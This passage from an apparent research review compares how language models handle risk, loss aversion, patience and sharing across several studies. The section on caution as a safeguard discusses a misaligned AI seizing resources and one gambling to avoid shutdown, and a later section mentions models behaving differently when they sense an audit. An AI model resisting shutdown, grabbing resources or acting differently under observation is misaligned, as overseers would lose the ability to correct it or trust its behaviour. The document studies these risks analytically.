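The largest comparison is by Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*. They tested 50 models that were available in January 2025, from small open ones to GPT-4o, and asked each question 100 times. There were five tasks:

- The model said whether it was risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving.
- It rated its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.
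- It decided how much of $10 to bet, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the amount.
- It picked one of six even gambles, from a sure $28 (option 1) to a toss between $2 and $70 (option 6).
- It divided money between a stock index fund and a Treasury bond, on a scale from 0 (all in the bond) to 10 (all in the fund).

The table shows average answers to the last four tasks for a selection of the models.

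| Model | Self-rating (0–10) | Bet out of $10 | Gamble picked (1–6) | Index fund (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION 7B | 7.0 | $6.00 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.3 | $9.56 | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| o1-preview | 7.1 | $4.10 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o | 5.9 | $3.39 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 | 4.5 | $4.09 | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.4 | $0.00 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 0.0 | $5.90 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

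Ouyang and colleagues conclude that each model has a stable "risk persona". They have good evidence for this within a task, but the personas are much less stable across tasks. When they multiplied the money in the index-fund task by 100, for instance, the ranking of the models barely changed. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet bet nearly all of its $10 and picked cautious gambles from the menu. Baichuan2 7B rated its willingness to take risks at zero, then bet more than half of its money. Gemma 2 9B bet nothing, yet put 70% into the index fund. A firm that chose a model based on one task could be surprised by its behavior in another.

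Some of the spread probably reflects confusion, since the study had no competence test like Ross and colleagues'. One small model, Yi 6B, gave answers to the $10 bet with a standard deviation of $6.46, which is possible only if some were below $0 or above $10. The results also list identical figures for two Llama 3.2 models of different sizes on three tasks, which looks like a copying error.

The $10 bet is ambiguous as well. If the winnings are pure profit, each dollar bet earns 15.5 cents on average. If they include the stake, each dollar loses 17.5 cents on average. A risk-neutral model should bet all $10 under the first reading and nothing under the second. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, bet $4.10 on average, but its answers varied almost as much as they could, so it must have bet close to all or nothing nearly every time. It may have been indifferent to risk and unsure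 how to read the question, although its average looks like moderate caution.

### Does safety training make models cautious?

Ouyang and colleagues also report that models with better safety ratings tend to be more risk-averse. The link is weak, as the ratings explain only 8% to 9% of the differences in two of the tasks. To test for a causal effect, they further trained five models on 178 short dialogues that reward harmless, helpful and honest answers. They then repeated the risk tasks and an ethics test.

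Mistral 7B, a small model with little earlier safety training, changed the most. Its ethics score rose from about 51% to 98%, its average bet fell from $5.65 to $1.05, and its index-fund score fell from 5.8 to 3.5. Across the five models, a 10-point gain on the ethics test was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in risk appetite, depending on the task.

This is better evidence than the correlation, because it compares each model with itself. Most of the models did about as well on intelligence tests as before. The researchers also checked whether the models were just reacting to the word "risk" in the training dialogues. The helpfulness and honesty dialogues don't contain it, but Mistral still called itself risk-averse every time after training on either set.

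But the causal claim rests on five models, however many answers each gave. GPT-4o's ethics score fell from about 94% to 92% instead of rising, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that already have extensive safety training. The main comparison also lacks a model trained on 178 neutral dialogues, and that training might have changed the model's answers too. The effect was also not always towards caution. After training on helpfulness or honesty alone, Mistral picked safer gambles from the menu but put more money into the index fund.

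The fully trained Mistral may have stopped responding to differences in risk. Whether the prompt told it to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, it bet $0 and picked the second-safest gamble every time. Ouyang and colleagues see this as caution that instructions can't override, but a model that had learned to give one fixed answer would produce the same results. Its score on a sentiment-recognition test fell from 70% to 17%. When it was used to predict investment from company earnings calls, most of its forecasts were zero, the score for "no change" or "no information".

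Even the untrained Mistral's risk preference is unclear, because the paper's results conflict. In one set, 54% of the model's self-descriptions are risk-neutral and 4% are risk-loving, while in another, 54 of 89 answers are risk-loving and none are risk-neutral. An earlier version of the study, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, describes the model as mostly risk-neutral, so the later paper may have swapped two columns.

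The newer models that Marks and Vollberg tested have presumably had far more safety training than Mistral 7B, and most of them still took good gambles. So a little extra training can change how a small model handles risk, but there is only weak evidence that safety training makes leading models too risk-averse. An update can change how an agent handles risk even when it is meant to change something else, so a firm should repeat its tests after every update.

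### Copying people's caution

Yechiam and Tarabeih tested whether imitating what people reportedly do is another source of bias in GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024. In one experiment, the prompt described two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and reported that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That preference isn't evidence that people like Tenits more, since 12 is more than 11. But both models concluded that people favor Tenits, and themselves became more willing to take a sure payment in Tenits.

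In another experiment, the prompt described a made-up study of coin-toss bets. Qwen's λ was 1.74 when the study's participants avoided losses and about 0.93 when they sought gains. GPT-4o's λ also fell, from about 1.24 to 1.07. Changing the study's size from 43 to 10,583 participants made almost no difference, although a larger sample is stronger evidence.

The researchers then gave the models real scientific papers that describe loss aversion as a bias. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 without an abstract, 1.04 after it read the abstract of the meta-analysis with the human estimate of 1.07, and 1.79 after it read the one with 1.96. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that research on a bias can therefore create the bias in models. But the researchers had told the models to answer using only the information provided, so GPT-4o may just have been following instructions. The made-up study is better evidence because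 its prompt had no such instruction.

These results don't directly show what models absorb in training, because the reports were in the prompt. Marks and Vollberg provide a little evidence about training. They found strong ratings for gains even in a version of Llama 3.1 trained only on raw text, so at least that tendency doesn't need later training on human feedback. For an agent at work, copying from the prompt may matter more. If a purchasing agent reads a memo about how nervous other buyers have become, it may become more cautious without learning anything new about the purchase.

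### The story around the numbers

In *An Analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) tested whether the setting of a gamble affects models' choices when the numbers stay the same. He gave five models three options with the same average payoff (a certain 0.5 points, an even chance of 1 point, or a one-in-four chance of 2 points) and described them either as gains or as losses avoided. Prospect theory predicts more risk-taking when the options are described in terms of losses.

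The models behaved that way in a story about a championship game. They took the riskiest option 86% of the time when their team was behind and 1% of the time when the game was tied. In a story about changing careers, they did the opposite, choosing the safe option 87% of the time under threat of loss and 42% of the time otherwise. In a story about a business merger, the description made little difference overall. An agent's attitude to losses in one kind of task may therefore not predict its attitude in another.

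The championship result is weaker evidence of loss aversion than it looks. A guaranteed half point is enough to win a tied game, but it is worth very little when the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. An unbiased coach who cares only about winning would therefore play safe in the first case and take a risk in the second.

Payne also gave GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 the same choices in purely mathematical form, and both rated the options equally good every time. He concludes that the bias is in the language of the stories. But o3's explanations refer to a linear value function, apparently because the prompt specified one, which amounts to telling the model to be risk-neutral.

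Letting a model reason before it answers barely reduced its bias in the cleanest comparison in Payne's study, which tested Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. On a scale with a maximum of 2, the change in risk-taking between gains and losses was 1.68 with reasoning and 1.80 without it in the championship story, and 0.56 and 0.64 in a story about a border dispute. In the military stories, o3 correctly worked out that the averages were equal about 85% of the time, but the description still affected its choices.

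The results from June 2026 are more encouraging, although Marks and Vollberg did not set out to compare reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning models GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.2 followed the averages closely, while GPT-4o mini took more than half of the bad gambles. GPT-4o mini is also older, so reasoning may not explain the difference. It seems plausible that reasoning helps an agent do the sums in a simple gamble but helps much less when a story suggests how a sensible person would act.

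### Caution as a safeguard

Caution sometimes protects the principal. Marks and Vollberg point out that an agent maximizing average returns will take risks its users find unacceptable. A strategy can also have a high average return and still be very likely to end in bankruptcy. Suppose an agent stakes its whole budget on a coin toss that either wins one and a half times the stake or loses all of it. If it does this ten times, its budget grows more than ninefold on average, but it goes bankrupt in 1,023 cases out of 1,024.

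The option with the highest estimated payoff is often the one an agent has overestimated most. A preference for safe options gives some protection against such errors. It may also help explain why the models in Payne's three English-language military stories chose the most aggressive option only once in more than 700 decisions.

Some AI safety proposals would deliberately make AI systems risk-averse. A very capable system might turn out to have goals its developers never intended, and might try to seize resources to pursue them. If it were risk-averse enough, it would prefer a small, certain reward for cooperating to a slim chance of getting everything.

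Suppose a system can have 1% of a pool of resources for certain if it cooperates, or a 10% chance of all of it and otherwise nothing. With the value function x^a, where x is the percentage of the pool, the certain share is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.1 · 100^a. The system cooperates only if a is below 0.5. At the human estimate of 0.88, the gamble is worth more than five times as much as the certain share. This safeguard would therefore need much stronger risk aversion than people usually show in experiments, and that aversion would have to hold at stakes far beyond a £12 gamble. The system would also have to believe that it would get the promised reward.

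Human-style loss aversion could even make things worse. In prospect theory, people tend to gamble to avoid a sure loss. With both exponents at 0.88, they would rather toss a coin between losing $1,000 and losing nothing than lose $500 for certain. A system that treated shutdown as a sure loss might take a large risk to prevent it. Caution therefore works as a safeguard only if the system stays cautious when it faces losses, and tests that offer only gains can't show whether it does.

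### When avoiding one risk creates another

Avoiding one risk can mean accepting another. Suppose a food bank's agent orders fresh meals, and either 100 or 200 people will come, with equal probability. If it orders 100 meals, none are wasted, but half the time 100 people go hungry. If it orders 200, everyone eats, but half the time it throws away 100 meals. An agent averse to waste orders 100 and looks prudent in the accounts, despite the large risk that people go hungry.

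Savings involve a similar tradeoff, since bonds protect a saver from a market crash but make it more likely that the money runs out in old age. Caution is most useful when the safe option is also safe for the people affected, and when the possible loss is permanent or affects many decisions at once. If delay or inaction causes the harm, more caution makes the outcome worse. A principal who wants a cautious agent should specify which loss it must avoid, because an agent that is only told to be careful may protect the budget instead of the people it was meant to help.

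## Testing for impatience, and what it does to long-term decisions

An agent can make a poor decision even when nothing is uncertain, if the cost comes now and the benefit years later. Suppose a housing association can spend $100,000 on a roof this year to avoid $200,000 of water damage in ten years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, avoiding the damage is worth $122,783 today, almost $23,000 more than the repair costs. At 12%, avoiding the damage is worth only $64,395, which is more than $35,000 less than the repair costs. The repair breaks even at about 7.2%, the rate at which money doubles in ten years.

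An association should repair the roof if it can borrow at 5%, but may be right to leave it if it has to pay 12%. If an agent used the 12% rate to decide on 50 such roofs for an association that can borrow at 5%, the association would give up about $1.1 million in today's money, and nobody would notice the mistake until the ceilings leaked.

### How a plan can reverse itself

The calculation above uses exponential discounting, in which an amount x that arrives after t years is worth

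V = x / (1 + r)^t

where r is the discount rate. Each year of delay removes the same proportion of the value. Hyperbolic discounting uses a different formula:

V = x / (1 + kt)

Here k sets how steeply value falls at the start. If k is 0.15, the first year of delay removes 13% of the value, but the tenth removes 6% of what remains.

This difference matters when an agent makes a plan and carries it out later. Suppose the roof needs its $100,000 repair in five years, and the damage would come ten years after that. An agent with a k of 0.15 values the cost at $57,143 today and the avoided damage at $61,538, so it plans the repair. When the repair is due, the agent values the cost at $100,000 and the avoided damage at $80,000, so it cancels. Its preference reverses three years and four months before the due date. If the agent then reschedules the work for five years later, it will approve the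 new plan and cancel that one too.

An exponential agent doesn't do this. The damage always comes ten years after the repair, so the agent makes the same choice on every date. A buyer can look for hyperbolic discounting by converting an agent's choices into annual interest rates. With a k of 0.15, a hyperbolic agent's implied rate is 15% for a delay of one year and 9.6% for a delay of ten. People often show this bias towards the present, and *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) notes that researchers have not fully mapped it in AI assistants.

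### The early finding of steep discounting

Three models, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, passed the competence test in the waiting game that Ross and colleagues ran in 2024. All three discounted the future more steeply than the people in a 1991 experiment.

The hyperbolic formula fitted the two OpenAI models almost perfectly, but it explained only 57% of the variation in Gemini's answers, so Gemini's k is a poor guide to what it would choose. The prompt also left out whose money was at stake and what interest it could earn. Fish and colleagues argue that the competence test in this game mostly measured consistency. A model could pass it without being able to apply an interest rate.

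### Sixteen newer models

Fish and colleagues tested the patience of the same 16 models that divided work between employees in their equality test. Each model chose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger amount after one month, six months, one year or five years. The one-month offers ran from $100.10 to $105, and the five-year offers from $111 to $250. The researchers asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the two options in half of the trials.

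The score is an annual interest rate. A user with rate r should be indifferent between $100 now and 100 · e^(rt) dollars after t years, and should wait for any offer above that. For each model, the researchers found the rate that best predicted how often the model waited. This is roughly the rate at which the model starts to wait more often than not.

The formula compounds interest continuously instead of once a year, which makes the rates slightly lower. On this scale, the switching value for the roof is 6.9% instead of 7.2%. The table lists the models by their five-year rate.

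| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 11.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 8.4% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.1% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 6.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 6.6% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 5.5% |
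| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.4% | 4.8% | 7.3% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 8.4% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 4.1% |
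| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% |

If we assume the five-year rates also hold for ten years, ten of these models would repair the roof and five would let it leak. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate is almost exactly at the switching value, and its five-year answers were the least consistent of all. If the damage were 20 years away, the switching value would fall to 3.5%, and all 16 models would refuse the repair. An agent that looks patient over five years can therefore still refuse repairs that would prevent damage 20 years away.

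In a separate test, Fish and colleagues told 15 of the models which interest rate the user wanted and offered amounts close to the switching point. All 15 chose correctly at least 94% of the time, so bad arithmetic does not explain the rates in the table. Those are the rates the models use when nobody specifies one.

The results also held when the researchers gave the user one of 36 names. Across six models, the choice of model accounted for 98% of the variation in scores, and the names made almost no difference. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which used an average rate of 13.0% for names associated with women and 12.3% for those associated with men.

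### Why a month looked so expensive

Gemini 3 Pro Preview's one-month rate of 24.8% looks alarming, but it means that the model wanted about $102.09 in a month instead of $100 now. Claude 4.5 Opus wanted $100.48. The five-year rates are closer together, yet the gap in dollars is much larger, at about $157 against $134. (The paper describes a search over rates from 0% to 20%, so the 24.8% must come from a wider search that it doesn't describe.)

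Gemini 3 Pro Preview is the only model whose discount rate falls at every step from one month to five years, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. But the hyperbolic formula doesn't fit its rates well. A value of k that gives 24.8% at one month would give about 22% at one year and 16% at five years, well above the actual 12.0% and 9.0%.

Fish and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the model counts a fixed cost for any wait, however long. A cost of $1.34 on top of a steady 9% a year would produce rates of 24.8%, 11.5%, 10.2% and 9.2% at the four delays, which is much closer to the observed rates. This explanation also fits one run in which the model took $100 now over $105 in a month, writing that the hassle of tracking the payment outweighed the extra $5 and that the payer might default.

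The two explanations have very different consequences for large sums. To give up $10,000 now, a hyperbolic agent with the same k would require $10,209 in a month, while an agent with a fixed cost of $1.34 would require only $10,077. A test with larger amounts could therefore distinguish the two explanations. If the cause is a fixed cost, a budget-holder can ignore it, because $1.34 is too little to affect a decision about a $100,000 repair.

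All six Claude models used a higher discount rate for five years than for one, the opposite of what hyperbolic discounting predicts. They may be comparing a short wait with a savings account and a long one with the stock market. An agent that discounts this way undervalues distant benefits more than its one-year rate would suggest.

### Are current models steep discounters?

Newer models are mostly not impatient, at least on simple questions about money. The 2024 finding covers three models that are now obsolete. Of the 16 newer ones, 14 had an overall rate between 3.8% and 7.5%, which many savers and firms would consider normal. But the newest of these date from November 2025, and developers have released many models since. A new version can also be less patient than the last, as when Google's overall rate rose from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

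In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire that asks people to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and found that language models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people. This comparison with people is a poor guide to what a principal needs. The two studies also don't show that models have become more patient since 2024, because they have no models in common and differ in their longest delay (50 years against five) and in their formula.

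Even that much patience implies a high interest rate. The questionnaire counts delays in days, and the human k was about 0.013, which means a person would want $139 in 30 days instead of $100 now. The equivalent amount is $113 for a model with a third of that k and $105 for one with an eighth. Even $105 is more than any model in the test by Fish and colleagues typically required for a month's wait. An agent can therefore be far more patient than people and still require much more for waiting than a bank account would pay in interest.

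Too much patience can be just as harmful. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline between one and five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, still picked the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended largely on which option was listed first. Leading models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 chose the sum that would arrive in time in at least 95% of cases. So did the Claude models, but the smaller ones seemed to follow a crude rule that failed when the deadline was further away. A firm that uses an AI agent to plan for a loan due in three years should test it for both too little and too much patience.

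### Looking for a job

Many real decisions are harder than a one-off question that describes both options completely, because the agent has to judge whether something better will come along. Cook and colleagues tested this kind of decision with a job search, using eight of the open models from their dictator game.

The prompt puts the model in the position of an unemployed worker who each day gets a fixed benefit and one job offer. The worker can accept the offer and earn that wage permanently, or decline it and get a new offer the next day. The prompt gives the average offer, how much offers vary, and the chance that the worker dies on any given day. The stated goal is to maximize lifetime income.

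In a simplified version, the benefit is $50 a day, every offer is either $100 or $200 a day with equal probability, and today's offer is $100. Suppose the agent has a discount factor (δ) of 0.5, so a dollar tomorrow is worth 50 cents today. A permanent wage of $100 a day is then worth $200, and a permanent wage of $200 a day is worth $400. If the agent rejects the offer, it gets $50 today and an offer tomorrow worth $300 on average, which is worth $150 today. Accepting and rejecting are both worth $200, so an agent with a δ below 0.5 takes the job and one with a δ above 0.5 waits.

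The researchers inferred δ from each model's choices. They showed the model a range of wages and looked for its reservation wage, the wage at which it switched from rejecting offers to accepting them. They discarded a set of answers if a random pattern described it better, if the model accepted low wages more often than high ones, or if the model made errors more than half the time on either side of the switch. For each remaining reservation wage, they calculated the δ that would make it the best choice.

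The average δ for most models was between 0.2 and 0.8. In the job version of the task, each period is a day, so these values would make the models implausibly impatient if taken literally. Even with a δ of 0.8, $1,000 due in 30 days would be worth $1.24 now. A discount rate of 5% a year corresponds to a daily δ of more than 0.999.

But the estimates were erratic. For the same model and the same story, δ typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim to have found "stable discounting patterns". Many reservation wages didn't fit any δ, often because the model was willing to accept less than its benefit. Gemma 3, the largest of the eight models, did best, with a δ for 874 of its 1,080 reservation wages. Phi 4 Reasoning had a δ for 324 of 758. Mistral 7B, the smallest, accepted almost every offer and had a δ for essentially none.

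Most models' patience also depended on the story used to present the problem. Cook and colleagues also framed it as selling a good or a financial asset, partly to stop models from recognizing a textbook exercise. Compared with the asset version, the job version made four of the seven models more patient and two less patient, and left one unchanged.

### Why the two tests disagree

The models in the job search may not have weighed the future at all. Suppose offers average $200 with a standard deviation of $50, and an agent accepts any offer above the average. This rule implies a discount factor (δ) of 0.71 when the benefit is $150 and 0.33 when it is $190. When the benefit is $210, no δ fits, because the agent accepts some jobs that pay less than the benefit. A single rule that ignores time could therefore produce a wide spread of discount factors, and some cases where none fits.

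The results point in this direction for some models. The reservation wages of the two Phi 4 reasoning models responded more than ten times as strongly to the average offer as to the benefit. A higher chance of dying should have lowered reservation wages, because a worker who may not live long has less reason to wait. It had no clear effect on seven of the eight models, and it slightly raised OLMo 2's reservation wage.

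Waiting for a better offer is also risky, and Cook and colleagues assume that the models don't mind risk. A model that accepts a mediocre job out of caution therefore gets a low δ even if it values next year's money highly. In a one-off question, by contrast, a model can answer by recalling the interest rate on a savings account. Fish and colleagues also tested different models, mostly leading commercial systems, while the job search used open models with at most 27 billion parameters.

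For these reasons, an agent that scores well on one-off questions may still be impatient in a long task, and one that shows a low δ in a job search wouldn't necessarily neglect a roof. The low δ is still a warning, because an agent that settles for the first decent offer costs its principal money, whatever the cause. A purchasing agent could do the same when it looks for a supplier, and the other side in a negotiation could exploit its hurry.

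### Does training for quick answers cause impatience?

Cook and colleagues suspect that assistants learn to settle matters quickly because developers train them to satisfy users, who tend to like a direct answer without many follow-up questions. The idea is plausible, but they don't test it in the paper.

The best available comparison is between Phi 4 and its reasoning model, which Microsoft built by training Phi 4 further. If a habit of quick answers causes impatience, the reasoning model should be more patient. It was more patient in the job version, with an estimated δ of about 0.55 against 0.20 for Phi 4, but less patient in the asset version, at 0.35 against 0.58. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found mixed effects when models reasoned step by step before choosing. A model with 4 billion parameters became more biased towards the present, while one with 8 billion became more patient.

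The commercial models also do not generally become less patient as developers refine them. Claude's overall rate fell from 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus, and OpenAI's fell from 6.7% for GPT-4o to 4.9% for GPT-5, although the rate rose for Google's latest model. This is weak evidence against the conjecture, because developers changed many other things between versions. A proper test would measure one model's patience before and after training on human feedback, as Ouyang and colleagues did for caution. Until someone runs that test, buyers have no good reason to assume that a chattier or faster model is less patient.

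### Giving up partway

Impatience can also make an agent abandon a task it has already started. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) studies this with a mathematical model of an agent that moves through a network of tasks towards a reward. The agent counts the cost of its next step in full, but multiplies later costs and the reward by a present-bias factor between 0 and 1. It quits when the cost it perceives exceeds the discounted reward.

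Suppose an agent has to move a charity's records to a new database, which will save the charity the equivalent of $1,500. The three steps cost $200, $200 and $800 in computing and staff time, so the job is worth doing. An agent with a present-bias factor of 0.5 values the reward at $750. At the start, it perceives a cost of $200 plus half of the remaining $1,000, or $700, and goes ahead. Before the second step, it perceives $600 and continues. Before the last step, it faces the full $800 and quits, leaving the charity with no new database after spending $400.

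An agent that refused the job at the outset would have done less damage. The order of the steps also matters, because the same agent would never start if the $800 step came first. A principal could therefore schedule the hardest step first to find out early whether the agent will finish.

This is only a theory, and a language model may stop early for other reasons, such as wrongly believing that it has finished. Telling these causes apart requires tests that follow an agent over time. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) adapts a classic psychology experiment in which people can take a small reward now or wait for a larger one. Language models face this choice minute by minute alongside other agents, and the analysis uses survival methods, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live. Unlike a single question,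 these methods can show whether the chance of giving in rises or falls during the wait.

Even in such a test, choosing the smaller, earlier reward isn't always a bias. The paper notes that in people, the link between waiting as a child and doing well later depends partly on how reliable their surroundings are. An agent that has seen promised payments fail to arrive might sensibly take the smaller reward, so a tester should make sure the larger one is believable.

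Some safety researchers would see a short horizon as protection, since a system that gives little weight to the distant future has less reason to pursue a secret plan over many years. But the same short horizon would make it a poor choice for maintaining a roof, managing a pension or doing anything else whose main benefits come late.

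## Whether a test result holds in the real job

A housing association might use Claude 4.5 Opus to plan its repairs because the model's five-year discount rate of 5.8% is close to what the association pays to borrow. But that rate comes from a test in which the model chose between $100 now and a larger sum later, which didn't involve repairs, tenants or contractors. A model can behave differently when its role or the scenario changes, and some apparent preferences are mistakes or repeated textbook answers.

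### Adviser, player or agent

Cook and colleagues presented the dictator game to each model in three ways, keeping the rules the same. In one prompt, they told the model to act as Player A, who divides the pot. In another, they addressed the model directly and made the user the recipient of its offer. In the third, they asked the model to advise Player A. The table shows the estimated offers.

| Model | As adviser | As Player A | To the user |
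|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

Llama 4 Scout advised Player A to give about 1%, but gave about 45% when it was the player. The two Mistral Small models changed almost as much, while OLMo 2 hardly changed.

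An agent makes the decision, like a player, but the money belongs to someone else, as it does for an adviser. None of these roles therefore matches an agent's exactly. As players, eight of the ten models scored high enough on guilt that they would give away half of the trade-fair refund. As advisers, five of the ten offered 6% or less, so those five might well keep the refund for the firm. The other five offered between 30% and 53%, so some models keep the bias even when working for someone else.

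The table also gives some evidence about why models share. If training had simply taught them to please the user, they should offer the most when the user gets the money. Phi 4 and Llama 4 Maverick did, but Mistral Small 3.1 offered 16% to the user and 44% to an unknown Player B.

Role also affected loss aversion. When Ross and colleagues had GPT-4 play a teenager or a senior citizen in the gambling game, it became less loss-averse. When it gave advice, it recommended less loss aversion to senior citizens than to younger people, which is odd, since retired people have less time to recover from a loss. But the researchers asked each of these questions only ten times. An answer that a model gives nine times out of ten could have a true frequency anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%.

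### The same payoffs in another story

In the currency version of the dictator game, a trader holds a position worth $100,000 and can offer it to a large buyer at a discount. The trader loses the discount if the buyer accepts and sells at full price if the buyer refuses, so the discount is a gift, just as an offer is in the original game. Both Llama 4 models offered no discount. Across the models, offers generally fell as the other party became more anonymous and the stories had less wording about dividing something.

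A model that splits a pot but won't discount a trade may be following two customs correctly, since nobody owes a currency buyer a discount and people also share less with strangers. Even so, a score from a sharing game would badly overstate what such a model gives away as a trader. The comparison also changes both the setting and the model's role, because the currency prompt asks what the trader should choose, which makes the model an adviser. Llama 4 Scout gave almost nothing as an adviser even in the original game.

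Changing the story also changed patience, in both directions. When the job search replaced the sale of a financial asset, the estimated discount factor (δ) rose from about 0.18 to 0.64 for Mistral Small 3.1 and fell from about 0.96 to 0.44 for OLMo 2. In the earlier example with two possible wages, where the decision flips at 0.5, one model would switch from taking the first offer to waiting, and the other would do the reverse. (The OLMo 2 figures are shaky, since few of its answers fitted any discount factor.)

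### When the model knows the game

The job search problem comes from a 1970 paper by the economist John McCall, and many of the models recognized it immediately. Cook and colleagues suggest that this knowledge made most models more patient. Their explanation would also mean that it made OLMo 2 and Phi 4 less patient, and it is hard to see why knowing the same textbook problem would have opposite effects. Cook and colleagues accept that there may be other explanations.

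Test results may be a worse guide to real behavior for more capable models. Cook and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lorè and Heydari in which the more advanced models often recognized a game and recalled the correct strategy. They also cite Salecha and others, who found that GPT-4 described itself as more outgoing and emotionally stable when the context implied that someone was judging its answers. An agent might similarly divide money more evenly in an audit than at work.

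Researchers disagree about whether to disguise the game, as Cook and colleagues did. Gui and Toubia argued in 2023 for telling the model how the experiment varies, because a model that has to guess may fill in details the researcher never intended. Openness may suit research that uses models to simulate people, but disguise seems better for a buyer, and a copy of a real work order is the best disguise.

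A model that recites an answer may also ignore the payoffs. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o's choices barely changed with the payoff structure across 18 scenarios, and they treat fair-looking choices that barely vary as a sign that a model has recognized the game. Cook and colleagues, however, consider it a strength when a model's offers don't change with the size of the pot.

Multiplying every payoff by ten shouldn't change the choice of an agent that follows Fehr and Schmidt's formula, but changing the price of giving should. For example, an agent with a guilt parameter of 0.6 shares a refund when there are no fees, but keeps it when fees take 75 cents of every dollar it gives. If the agent gives away half at every price, it is following a habit rather than the formula, and a guilt parameter fitted to one price won't predict what it does at another. A tester who varies only the size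 of the pot will miss this.

### Mistakes that look like preferences

If a purely selfish model answers the dictator game at random one time in five, its offers will average 10% of the pot, which looks like mild generosity. The random offers average half the pot and the rest are zero. The errors can't cancel out because no offer can be below zero. The full set of offers shows the mistake, with a tall spike at zero and a few offers scattered across the rest of the range.

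Random answers affect a switching point less. Suppose a model would wait a month for anything above $105 but answers at random a fifth of the time. It then waits in 10% of cases below $105 and 90% of cases above. The share of cases in which it waits still crosses 50% at $105, so the measured switching point stays the same.

In real work, an agent's error can look like prudence. Fish and colleagues ran a purchasing test in which the best plan always used at least 95% of the budget. Models without built-in reasoning spent less of the budget on average, even when counting only plans that stayed within it. They also went over budget more often. A manager who saw only the unspent money might think the agent was thrifty, when it was bad at fitting purchases into a budget.

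Reasoning models can also make inconsistent choices. In the job search, Phi 4 switched fairly cleanly from rejecting low wages to accepting high ones, but Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, a related model with more training, often accepted wages below its own switching point and rejected wages above it. Whatever its value, a discount factor fitted to those answers is a poor measure of the model's patience.

### Evidence that scores are stable

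Fish and colleagues reach a more encouraging conclusion. Their reliability score for patience is based on how often a model waits at each amount. A perfectly consistent model would switch from never waiting to always waiting at a single amount, and a model scores lower the further it departs from that pattern. Fifteen of the 16 models scored at least 0.80 out of 1, and newer models tended to score higher. In the work-allocation test, 12 of the 16 scored at least 0.80.

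The test with 36 user names is further evidence of stability, although the paper gives the test's delay as one month in one place and one year in another. One year seems right, because Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rates in this test were close to its usual one-year rate and far below its one-month rate.

Ross and colleagues' checks on older models support the same conclusion. When they changed the answer format and the order and labels of the options, only GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its strategy significantly. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B shifted slightly in the waiting game.

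Some evidence also suggests that a score predicts behavior outside its own test. Fish and colleagues compared their equality scores with the survey on political slant and with OpenAI's evaluation of political bias, and the results were consistent. But the survey ranked only four developers, so even a perfect match with the equality ranking would occur by chance one time in 24. A buyer also can't infer from a link with political slant how an agent will divide a budget.

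### How both findings can be true

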